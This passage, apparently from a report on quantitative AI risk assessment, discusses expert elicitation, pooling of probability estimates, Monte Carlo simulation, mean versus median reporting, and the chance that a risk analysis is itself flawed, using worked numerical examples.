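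Backup systems can fail together for the same reason. If one copy of an AI model writes code and another copy reviews it, both may miss the same flaw. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that analysts who study one AI system at a time overlook correlated failures across several systems.

Modelling every correlation is rarely practical, because each one adds another input to estimate. A small model that represents the one or two most important shared causes, such as skill in the network above, is usually better. If the team is unsure of the model's structure, it can build two or three different models. Even if these give different estimates of the risk, the same safeguard may reduce it most in all of them, which may be enough for a decision.

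### Catastrophes that nobody has listed

Even a perfect model of the blackout would not cover other disasters, so the estimates for listed scenarios add up to a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can be enough for comparing safeguards, but a developer that wants to show its risk is below a threshold needs an upper bound. Analysts can add an "other" row or box to show that the list is incomplete, but this doesn't help them identify the missing scenarios.

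In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to reduce the gap. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They want institutions to imagine more of the third group before they happen, working in repeated rounds. In each round, an agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely that catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. The agency then combines these figures with estimates for real events and publishes the result.

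In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and leaves it in New York subway cars, and 5,000 people then ride in them. The details help underwriters estimate the damage. They also show where someone could have stepped in, for instance by responding to suspicious requests to the AI system.

The writers and the underwriters work separately because they need different habits of mind. Writers should be imaginative, but a vivid story can make an unlikely event feel probable. Underwriters who did not write the story are freer to assign the event a very low probability. The procedure could therefore lower exaggerated estimates as well as reveal neglected risks.

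The model behind the proposal treats losses as a process with slow changes and sudden jumps, and concentrates on the jumps. Each kind of catastrophe has a rate λ (the expected number per year) and an average loss ξ, so its expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. The total is the sum over all observed and imagined kinds, plus an unknown amount for the unimagined ones. The model assumes that analysts who do not speculate systematically notice only a fraction π of the imagined risk, so they miss (1 − π) × λ × ξ. For example, if a catastrophe has a rate of 0.1% a year and would kill 20,000 people, the expected loss is 20 deaths a year. Analysts who notice 30% of this risk miss 14 of those expected deaths.

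This supports the procedure less than it may appear to. The shortfall of 14 deaths is measured against the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors by the underwriters, but in their basic treatment they assume these errors average out to zero. They acknowledge that there is no "reality check" on the estimated losses from an event that has not happened. They also consider the case where anxious underwriters greatly overestimate a risk, which could lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology without good reason.

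The proposal has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. The federal program asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, August 2026) called on the US government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

However, insurers in the Atlanta terrorism exercise estimate only losses, which they can work out from the buildings and workers they insure in the area. The probability of an AI catastrophe is much harder to estimate, and the exercise provides no evidence that underwriters can do it well.

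The stories are also hard to turn into risk estimates because they are so detailed. An attack on one street corner on one date has almost no chance of happening exactly as described. To estimate the risk of attacks of that kind, someone must decide how many similar attacks the story represents, and underwriters cannot get that number from the story itself. If the story has a chance of 1 in 10 million and represents 1,000 equally likely variations, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000. If it represents 10,000, the total is about 1 in 1,000.

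No number of rounds can guarantee a complete list. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the unimagined part stays unknown, and warn that people who have speculated at length may become overconfident and underestimate it. AI may also create new kinds of catastrophe faster than the writers can describe them.

Analysts can look for signs that a list of scenarios is far from complete by using a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose two teams work separately, each writes 40 scenarios, and only ten appear on both lists. Each team has found a quarter of the other's scenarios, which suggests that it has found about a quarter of the total. The total would then be about 160, and the teams have listed 70 of them between them. The true number is probably higher, because people who have read the same books tend to think of the same disasters. The method also only estimates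 how many scenarios are missing, so it cannot show whether the missing 90 are trivial or include the worst ones.

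## Obtaining probabilities when there is little data

Once the steps of a scenario are written down, each one needs a probability. The developer whose model finds software flaws still has a range of 0.1% to 100% for both the chance that criminals get past the safeguards and the chance that a catastrophe follows. The developer can narrow these ranges using records of past incidents, tests of AI systems, analogies with other events, and expert judgement.

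### Records, tests and analogies

Incident records are most useful for estimating the baseline, which is the risk without help from AI, and less useful for estimating how much AI adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* found that reports of incidents involving AI were too scarce for good statistics in 2025, and such reports also describe older models.

When an event is rare, a record with no occurrences is weak evidence about its rate. If no cyberattack had killed 1,000 people in 30 years of records, an analyst could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 10% a year. Ruling out every rate above the developer's threshold of 0.01% a year with the same confidence would take about 30,000 years without such an attack.

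Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, review several methods that researchers studying threats to humanity have used to get more information from little data. One is to count near misses. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, a century of observations will probably contain no strike, but it may contain several close passes.

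Another method is to extrapolate from small events to large ones, which requires an assumption about how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger. If one attack a year kills at least ten people, and each tenfold rise in deaths makes attacks ten times rarer, an attack that kills at least a million should happen about once in 100,000 years. If each tenfold rise makes them 30 times rarer, it should happen about once in 24 million years. A short record of small attacks could fit either assumption. Beard and colleagues found an even larger gap, of more than seven orders of magnitude, between two estimates of the risk that influenza research starts a pandemic, although both estimates used the same simple model.

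Tests of AI systems have a different limitation because they measure ability rather than harm. Benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) cost little to run and can cover every model. Red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave, and uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI, give fuller evidence, but they cost more and their results can be out of date as soon as a new model appears. None of these tests measures how many criminals will attempt an attack, so someone still has to translate a test score into a probability of harm.

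Analogies can fill some gaps in the data. If people broke the safeguards on nine of the developer's last ten models within a year, 90% is a natural starting point for the first input, and the team needs a reason to choose a lower number. The second input has no obvious precedent. The team could compare a mass-casualty cyberattack with ordinary ransomware, sabotage by governments or terrorism, and each comparison would give a different rate.

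Most estimates therefore depend at least partly on expert judgement. In the review by Beard and colleagues, every source on the threat from AI relied on it. Some questions suit experts better than others. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) describe the ideal question as one that researchers could answer by measurement in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. They also note that nobody may be good at predicting an outcome that depends heavily on behaviour. By this standard, experts are better placed to judge whether AI-written code would work against a power grid than how many people will want to use it that way.

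### The IDEA protocol

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people who know a field. One such procedure is the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It grew out of work on biosecurity for the Australian government, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out the steps:

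1. The organisers write questions that specify the event, the place, the period and the units, and ask outside specialists to check them for ambiguity.
2. They recruit 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds who can understand the questions. They do not select by age, reputation or publications, which are poor guides to who will answer well.
3. Each expert investigates and answers privately. Experts may consult anyone except each other.
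4. The organisers show everyone the answers under code names, and the group discusses them. A facilitator asks what could make the true value higher or lower, and clears up different readings of the question. The group does not have to agree.
5. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
6. The organisers average the second estimates and report the individual answers next to the average.

For a single event, each expert gives the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best guess. This order makes experts consider the evidence for extreme values before they settle on a number. For a quantity, there is a fourth question, which is how confident the expert is that the true value lies within the range. The analyst then adjusts all the ranges to the same level of confidence. If B is the best guess, L the lowest value, U the highest, C the stated confidence and S the standard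 level, the new range runs from

B − (B − L) × S/C to B + (U − B) × S/C.

An expert might be 60% confident that criminals will attempt between 10 and 100 attacks a year, with a best guess of 40. The formula for widening this range to 90% confidence gives −5 to 130, and the analyst raises the lower end to zero. The negative result suggests that the formula suits quantities that vary by tens of percent better than those that vary by factors of ten. Widening the range by ratios instead would give about 5 to 158.

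Hemming and colleagues illustrate the value of discussion with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on an Australian reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, and the remaining expert's very high answer pulled the average up to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe cannot be checked against a true figure in this way, so the organisers cannot tell whether an expert with an outlying answer has misread the question or noticed something everybody else missed.

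The standard version of the protocol does not specify whether a "best guess" is a mean, a median or the most likely value. When estimates span orders of magnitude, these can differ by a factor of 20 or more, so the organisers should tell the experts which one to give.

The protocol also averages the lower ends of the experts' ranges and, separately, the upper ends. If one expert's range is 0.1–1% and another's is 10–100%, the average range is about 5–50%, which excludes everything the first expert thought plausible. An alternative is to turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution and mix the distributions, so that both experts' ranges keep some probability. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge two large comparisons in which averaging the ranges performed poorly against this alternative.

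The main drawback is how much of the experts' time this takes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports that a single model of a cyberattack can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and security. The researchers also tested whether reviewers pay attention by sending a security expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of past cases.

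### Two ways to average

The choice of average hardly matters when experts roughly agree, but it matters a great deal when they differ by orders of magnitude. Imagine that two experts estimate the yearly risk from the developer's model at 10% and 0.01%. The arithmetic mean is

(10% + 0.01%) ÷ 2 ≈ 5%.

The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, is

√(0.1 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0032, or 0.32%.

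Statisticians call the corresponding methods linear and logarithmic pooling. A full logarithmic pool also averages the chances that the event does not happen and rescales the two averages so that they add up to 100%, which gives 0.33% here.

The arithmetic mean is the right answer if one expert is correct and each is equally likely to be. A 50% chance of a 10% risk plus a 50% chance of a 0.01% risk gives a 5% risk, by the same rule that Kaplan and Garrick used for bets. The arithmetic mean also gives consistent totals. Suppose one expert puts the risk of a cyber catastrophe at 10% and of a biological one at 0.01%, and the other says the reverse. Both then put the total risk at 10.01%, assuming that at most one catastrophe happens. The arithmetic means of the two risks also add up to 10.01%, but the geometric means add up to only 0.63%, far below both experts' total.

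The geometric mean treats disagreements as ratios, so 0.32% is about 32 times lower than one estimate and 32 times higher than the other. The lower estimate barely affects the arithmetic mean, which would still be about 5% if the more optimistic expert switched from 0.01% to one in a billion.

Logarithmic pooling also handles new evidence consistently. If both experts see evidence that makes the catastrophe's odds ten times higher, the pooled estimate rises to 3.2% whether the analyst pools before or after the experts update. With arithmetic pooling, the estimate is 35% if the analyst pools first and 26% if the experts update first. The drawback of geometric averaging is that one very low estimate can dominate the result. If the lower estimate were one in a billion, the geometric mean would fall to 0.001%, and if it were zero, the mean would be zero regardless of the other estimate.

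When a risk depends on a chain of steps, analysts can avoid one error by multiplying each expert's estimates together before averaging across experts. Suppose one expert puts the developer's two inputs at 50% and 0.2%, while another puts them at 0.2% and 50%. Each expert's estimates imply an overall risk of 0.1%. If the analyst first takes the arithmetic mean of each input, both become 25.1%, and the overall risk comes out at 6.3%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* avoids this by drawing all the inputs for each simulated outcome from the same expert.

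The remaining question is how much the team trusts each expert. If the team thinks there is only a 1 in 20 chance that the expert who said 10% is right, the weighted arithmetic mean is 0.51%, much closer to the geometric mean. A team that has no basis for such weights should report both the arithmetic and geometric means along with the individual estimates.

### Cooke's method of weighting experts

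Roger Cooke's "classical model" weights experts by their performance on calibration questions, which come from their own field and have answers the analysts know or will soon learn. Experts answer these along with the questions of interest. For each question, an expert states a median and a range they are 90% sure contains the true value.

The analyst scores each expert on statistical accuracy and information. With ten calibration questions, a good expert should expect one true value to fall outside their ranges. Colson and Cooke calculate that the probability of a good expert having three or more outside is 0.07, four or more 0.01, and five or more 0.002. These probabilities illustrate the accuracy score, where a low score means that a good expert would be unlikely to do so badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges.

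An expert's weight is the product of their accuracy and information scores, or zero if their accuracy is below a cutoff. Information scores usually differ between experts by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by orders of magnitude, so experts can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

In a simplified example, the expert who said 0.01% has an accuracy score of 0.5 and an information score of 1, for a product of 0.5. The expert who said 10% has an accuracy score of 0.07 and an information score of 2, for a product of 0.14. The weights are then 78% and 22%, and the weighted average is 2.2%, compared with 5% if the experts were weighted equally. If the cutoff for accuracy were 0.1, the second expert would have no weight and the average would be 0.01%. The estimated probability of a catastrophe could therefore depend on how an expert answered one or two calibration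 questions.

In 33 applications between 2006 and early 2015, fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Colson and Cooke found that weighting these experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting them equally. A fair test has to set the weights using some of the calibration questions and check them on the rest. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* describes such tests across 62 studies and concludes that performance weighting is worthwhile.

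These results come from fields where experts' answers can be checked. Beard and colleagues doubt that Cooke's method suits existential risk, because there are no past cases to score experts against. Analysts could score experts on near-term AI milestones instead, but nobody knows how well accuracy on those predicts accuracy about distant catastrophes. The method is more promising for individual steps, such as how often attackers get past a monitoring system, because similar questions have known answers.

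### Results from two groups of experts

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters estimated the probability of human extinction. The organisers published the results in 2023. The experts' median estimate for extinction from any cause was six times the superforecasters'. Kauk describes the gap on the risk from AI as roughly an order of magnitude.

The gap between experts and superforecasters has no simple explanation. Experts know more about the subject, but people who already worry about AI may be more likely to work on its risks. Superforecasters have proven records, but on questions that resolved much sooner than those about AI catastrophe will. If an analyst uses only one group's estimates, the choice of group can change the answer tenfold.

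A larger exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, covered a shorter period. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons in between. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only those within their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

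The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carried on as before. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards, both fell to about 12%, and all 24 averages stayed at 5% or more.

The study defined "catastrophic" as causing more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. A financial crash could therefore qualify without killing anyone. The study contrasts its results with those of forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths and estimated a 0.01–0.35% probability of catastrophe by 2030.

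The answer format may also have raised the estimates. An expert with no idea how severe the harm would be, who spread the points evenly over the five levels, would give catastrophic harm 20%. On a ten-level scale with one catastrophic level, the same expert would give it 10%. There is no proof that the participants answered this way, but the study warns that small changes in how the levels are defined could move some risks across the 10% line.

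Readers also cannot add up the probabilities of the 18 risks, because the categories overlap. If each risk had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all described the same event. The researchers did not ask for a combined estimate. The results are more useful for comparing risks, and for seeing where experts expect safeguards to help, than as inputs to a model of a particular attack.

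### Language models as estimators

Human experts are scarce, so some researchers have tried using language models in their place. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts and averaged its answers. The model could judge which test tasks were harder, it gave lower chances of success against stronger defences, and its estimates followed a similar trend to those of one of two groups of human experts. Its estimates of how much AI helps attackers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between two benchmarks of similar skills. These checks show that the model's answers are orderly, but not that its probabilities are right.

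Kauk's November 2026 study asked 241 models from 33 developers a much harder question, the one about extinction or disempowerment from the survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 10.0%. When the models named the most likely cause, 88% of the answers were loss of control over AI. Giving a model more time to reason hardly changed its estimate but raised the upper end of its stated range.

It is tempting to treat 241 similar answers as strong evidence. But averaging removes errors only to the extent that they are independent. If the errors of any two estimators have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* estimators is about as reliable as the average of

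*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to two.

Nobody has measured the correlation for this question, but it is probably high, because the models share sources and their developers use similar methods to shape their answers. If those sources include surveys of AI researchers, an analyst who averages the models' 10% with the surveys counts the same opinions twice. The problem is similar but milder with human experts who have read the same papers and attended the same conferences.

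Two patterns in the data are harder to explain if the models are only repeating published polls. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Newer models also agreed more closely with one another. This could mean that better models estimate the risk more accurately, or that their training data and methods are more alike. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether their answers change. Until someone does so, the 10% figure is evidence of how language models answer the question and adds little to what is known about the risk.

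### What a forecasting record can show

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Calibration is a skill that people can learn. According to Beard and colleagues, one hour of training in probability noticeably improved forecasters' accuracy. A good record is therefore evidence that someone handles uncertainty sensibly and is not wildly overconfident.

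A forecaster's track record is much weaker evidence of how well they judge rare events than common ones. If a forecaster gives 100 independent events a 0.1% chance each, but the true chance is ten times higher, at 1%, there is a 37% probability that none of them happens and the forecaster would look well calibrated.

Common scoring rules are not much help either. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), and lower scores are better. For an event with a true chance of 1%, a forecaster who says 1% can expect a score of 0.0099, and one who says 0.01% can expect 0.0100. Underestimating the chance by a factor of 100 therefore worsens the expected score by only about 1%. Forecasters can earn excellent records on everyday political questions without anyone learning whether their small probabilities are accurate to within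 a factor of ten.

Beard and colleagues report that superforecasters did significantly worse on questions about events more than 12 months ahead, and that it was unclear whether this was a limit of their abilities or of long-range forecasting in general. Forecasts for 2100 also depend on technologies and institutions that do not exist yet, so experience with today's questions may not transfer.

Analysts can still test forecasts of the earlier and more frequent steps in a scenario. The developer could ask its experts how many users will get past the safeguards in the next three months, how many of those the monitoring will miss, and how many grid companies will report an intrusion. The outcomes would be known before the decision on open release and would show which experts understand the early steps. They would be only indirect evidence about the last step, the chance that an attack kills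 1,000 people, so the range for that probability should stay wide.

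## Combining inputs that are uncertain by orders of magnitude

Suppose records, tests and experts have not helped the developer whose model finds software flaws narrow either of its two inputs, and each could be anywhere between 0.1% and 100%. Multiplying the two gives a yearly risk anywhere from 1 in a million to 100%. To learn more from the calculation, the team has to estimate how likely the values inside each range are and whether the two inputs tend to be high together.

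### The two inputs worked out

The team has no reason to favour one order of magnitude over another, so it gives each input a log-uniform distribution, in which the logarithm of the input is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. Each input then has a one-third chance of lying between 0.1% and 1%, the same chance of lying between 1% and 10%, and the same chance of lying between 10% and 100%. The team can write the inputs as 10⁻ᵃ and 10⁻ᵇ, where *a* and *b* are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (an input of 100%) to 3 (an input of 0.1%).

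The yearly risk is the product of the two inputs. We assume for now that they are independent, meaning that learning one would not change the team's estimate of the other.

The product is 10⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾. The sum *a* + *b* runs from 0 to 6 and is equally likely to be above or below 3, so the median risk is 10⁻³, or 0.1%.

**Mean.** A log-uniform input between *L* and *U* has the probability density 1 ÷ (*p* × ln(*U*/*L*)). To find the mean, the team multiplies this by *p* and integrates from *L* to *U*. The *p* cancels, which leaves

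(*U* − *L*) ÷ ln(*U*/*L*) = 0.999 ÷ 6.908 ≈ 14.5%.

For independent inputs, the mean of the product is the product of the means, so the mean risk is 14.5% × 14.5% ≈ 2.1%.

The risk exceeds 1% when *a* + *b* is less than 2. On a plot of *a* against *b*, the possible values fill a square with an area of 3 × 3 = 9, and those where *a* + *b* is less than 2 fill a triangle in one corner with an area of 2. The chance that the risk exceeds 1% is therefore 2/9, or 22%.

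The mean is 21 times the median, although both come from the same beliefs. The true risk has only a 16% chance of being above the mean. About two-thirds of the mean comes from the 5.6% of cases in which the risk is over 10%.

Independence is a strong assumption here, because more skilled criminals would raise both inputs. In the extreme case the inputs are perfectly correlated, so that *a* always equals *b* and the risk is simply one input squared. The median is still 0.1%, but the mean of the square is

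(1 − 0.001²) ÷ (2 × 6.908) ≈ 7.2%.

| | Independent inputs | Perfectly correlated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Median risk | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mean risk | 2.1% | 7.2% |
| Chance that the risk exceeds 1% | 22% | 33% |
| Middle 90% of the distribution | 0.0009% to 11% | 0.0002% to 50% |

The mean rises because very high values of one input are now always paired with very high values of the other. Very low values are also paired, but they contribute almost nothing to the mean. A team that reported only the median would not notice that its answer depends on the assumed correlation between the inputs.

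### Monte Carlo simulation

Most real models have too many inputs for this kind of algebra, so analysts let a computer draw the inputs at random. For the developer's model, each draw takes four steps:

1. Pick a random number *a* between 0 and 3, and another, *b*.
2. Convert them into the inputs 10⁻ᵃ and 10⁻ᵇ.
3. Multiply the inputs and record the product.
4. Start again.

Here are four invented draws:

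| *a* | *b* | First input | Second input | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.10 | 25% | 0.79% | 0.20% |
| 1.65 | 2.70 | 2.2% | 0.20% | 0.0045% |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 50% | 18% | 8.9% |
| 2.55 | 1.20 | 0.28% | 6.3% | 0.018% |

Their average of 2.3% is close to the exact mean only by luck, since without the third draw it would be 0.07%. The mean depends on a few large values, and a short run can easily include too many or too few of them. With 100 draws, the typical error in the simulated mean is about 0.7 percentage points, a third of the mean itself. With 10,000 draws, it is about 0.07 points. To find the median, the analyst sorts the recorded products and takes the middle one. The share of products above 1% gives the chance that the risk exceeds 1%. If two inputs are perfectly correlated, the computer uses the same random number for both.

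More draws only bring the simulation's results closer to what the team's assumptions imply. A million draws would give a mean of 2.09% but no new information about criminals.

### Which single number to report

Part of the dispute over the mean and the median goes back to work on extraterrestrial life. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, examined why simple estimates predict many civilisations in the galaxy even though astronomers see no sign of any. The usual method is to multiply single best guesses for several factors, such as the share of planets that develop life.

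Sandberg and colleagues give a toy example in which nine factors are multiplied to get the chance that a star produces a civilisation. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for every factor gives each star a 1 in a billion chance. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is around 10⁻⁴⁴. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew the factors at random, 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty. The average number of civilisations is 100 either way, but the random draws produce a few crowded galaxies and many sparse ones.

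Their more realistic model gives a mean of 27 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy and a median of 0.32. One of its inputs, the share of life-bearing planets on which intelligence develops, has the same distribution as the developer's inputs, log-uniform from 0.001 to 1. They also ran a version that drew each factor at random from other researchers' published estimates instead of from distributions they had chosen themselves.

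In 2022 a health economist applied this last technique to AI in an essay contest entry. He estimated the risk that an out-of-control AI would permanently disempower humanity, assuming that someone builds human-level AI. He adapted the six steps of Joe Carlsmith's argument to the contest's question and asked people in online communities that discuss AI risk to estimate the probability of each step. Forty-two people replied, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%.

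He then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts, each combining six randomly picked answers, one per step, usually from six different people. In just over half of these forecasts the risk was below 3%, while in about 5% it was 50% or more. His headline estimate was the forecasts' geometric mean, calculated on odds, which was 1.6%. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

The forecasts tend to be low because a probability cannot exceed 100%, so a sceptical answer on one step can lower a forecast by a larger factor than a confident answer on another can raise it. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. Raising one step to 100% lifts the result to 7.8%, but lowering one to 10% cuts it to 0.8%.

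### The case for the mean

Critics of the essay accepted the spread of forecasts but disputed the 1.6%, because the right figure for a bet is the arithmetic mean. If an event's chance is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the arithmetic mean is 25%. At that probability, a bet that pays $80 if the event happens and costs $20 if it does not gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of only 9%, and the same bet would then seem to lose $11 on average. Anyone who used the 9% figure would turn down good bets and spend too little on preventing disasters.

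The essay's own results show the problem. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the 5,000 synthetic forecasts. If those forecasts represent possible worlds, they alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35% = 2.7% to the chance of catastrophe, which is more than 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of all the forecasts was about 9.6%.

The work on extraterrestrial life does not support the geometric mean either. Each set of factors in its simulation implies some chance that the galaxy is empty, and its 21% is the arithmetic mean of those chances. The equivalent step for AI is to take the arithmetic mean of the chances of catastrophe. The surprise in the original problem came from replacing the mean *number* of civilisations with the *probability* that there are none. The chance of an AI catastrophe is already a probability, so there is no similar surprise.

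The economist replied that the geometric mean is a sensible default for pooling forecasts, but conceded that he had no principled reason to prefer it here. His main defence was that any single number leaves out what matters. He compared the situation to buying a house in a neighbourhood where one electrician did terrible work. The yearly risk of fire might average 10%, but any particular house has a risk of either about 1% or about 50%. Precautions designed for a 10% risk suit neither kind of house. The owner of a safe house can relax, while the owner of a dangerous one should replace the wiring, so finding out who did the wiring is more useful than refining the average.

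This is a good argument for publishing the whole distribution, but it doesn't support 1.6% as the chance of catastrophe. A buyer who cannot find out who did the wiring still needs insurance at the 10% rate. The distribution helps with planning only if the team knows what separates safe worlds from dangerous ones. Analysts can split a 10% risk into equal chances of 1% and 19%, or into a 10% chance of 99% and a 90% chance of 0.1%, depending on which facts they treat as settled. Some of those facts may also be open to influence. If the risk is high only when careless developers can build the most powerful systems, then governments and companies partly choose whether the risk is high.

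Another objection was that randomly mixing answers from different respondents ignores the correlation between them. People who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about others. When the economist instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers together, the arithmetic mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. He considered this difference tolerable in an analysis where the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. That is fair for the geometric mean, but mixing the answers had reduced the arithmetic mean by almost half.

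Critics also pointed out that the essay left out model uncertainty. All the forecasts used a single chain in which every step must go wrong. A model with several alternative routes to catastrophe, fed with similar answers, could produce a much higher figure. He agreed that the question needed separate treatment. He had tried merging some of the steps to leave four, which produced fewer very low forecasts but hardly changed the geometric mean. The four-step version was still a single chain, however, so this test did not address the critics' main point. He also accepted that the risk of AI catastrophe of every kind was well above 1.6%, and limited some of his claims to the scenario the essay modelled. He thought that adding routes might even lower the estimate for that scenario, for example if deliberate misuse became more likely and loss of control less likely as a result.

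For the developer, the probability of a catastrophe in the coming year is therefore 2.1%, given the team's beliefs. If the catastrophe would kill 1,000 people, the expected loss is 21 deaths a year, whereas using the median would give only one. The mean's weakness is that it depends heavily on the top of each range, where evidence is thin. If neither input could exceed 50%, the mean would fall from 2.1% to 0.6%. The median is no more reliable, because it depends just as much on the bottom of each range. If the team extended both ranges down to 0.01%, the median would fall tenfold, to 0.01%, while the mean would fall by less than half, to 1.2%. A team can therefore make the median reassuringly low just by admitting more uncertainty about how small the inputs might be.

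### The chance that the analysis itself is wrong

So far the calculation has assumed that the team's model is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a risk assessment only gives the probability of disaster on the condition that its own reasoning holds. If *r* is the assessment's estimate, *q* the chance that the assessment contains a serious flaw, and *s* the risk if it does, the overall risk is

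(1 − *q*) × *r* + *q* × *s*.

Suppose a team works out that a risk is 1 in a million a year. An outside reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw and, if there is one, a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The overall risk is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1 in 90,000. This is 11 times the team's estimate, and nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Checking the team's arithmetic to another decimal place would be pointless, while a second opinion on its reasoning could be worth a great deal.

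A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on the calculation.

"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk assessment into three kinds. The underlying theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The theory may be adequate but the model too narrow. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4–8. The calculation may also contain an error, such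 as the mix-up between imperial and metric units that destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999. The chance that an assessment is sound is the product of the chances that it avoids each kind of flaw. If those chances are 99.8% for the theory, 99.5% for the model and 99.7% for the calculation, the assessment has a 99% chance of being sound and a 1% chance of being flawed.

Their main case is particle physics. One safety study for a collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of destroying the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The study did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and the stars having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be around to observe a world that had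 not survived. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed and corrected this. Their corrected limit on the risk was even lower, less than 1 in a trillion, so a flaw does not always mean that the danger was underestimated.

Ord and colleagues accept that correcting an unknown error could just as well lower an ordinary probability as raise it, but they don't accept this for tiny probabilities, since almost any alternative to 1 in a billion is higher. Further checks can still help, even though each could also be wrong. If a second, independent analysis also has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. With the other figures unchanged, the overall risk in the example falls to about 1 in 900,000. This requires the two analyses to be independent, and teams that share a theory or a data set can share its mistakes.

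The hardest number to supply is *s*, the risk if the analysis is wrong. Without it, the team can only say that the overall risk is no higher than *r* + *q*, which in the example is about 1%, or 10,000 times the team's estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about the Large Hadron Collider, where the upper bound on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

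The correction matters most when an estimate is very low, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. If the developer's mean is 2.1%, a 10% chance of a flaw raises the total only to 2.4% when the risk given a flaw is 5%. But a 10% chance of a serious flaw may be far too optimistic for a model of AI catastrophe. If the chance is 50%, the total could be 6% when the risk given a flaw is 10%, or 1.1% when it is 0.1%. The correction can therefore raise or lower the estimate, and *s*, the risk given a flaw, matters as much as anything in the model. Very low estimates do appear in AI risk assessment, usually when someone multiplies a long chain of small probabilities for a single scenario, and those need the correction in its original form.

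### Probability bounds

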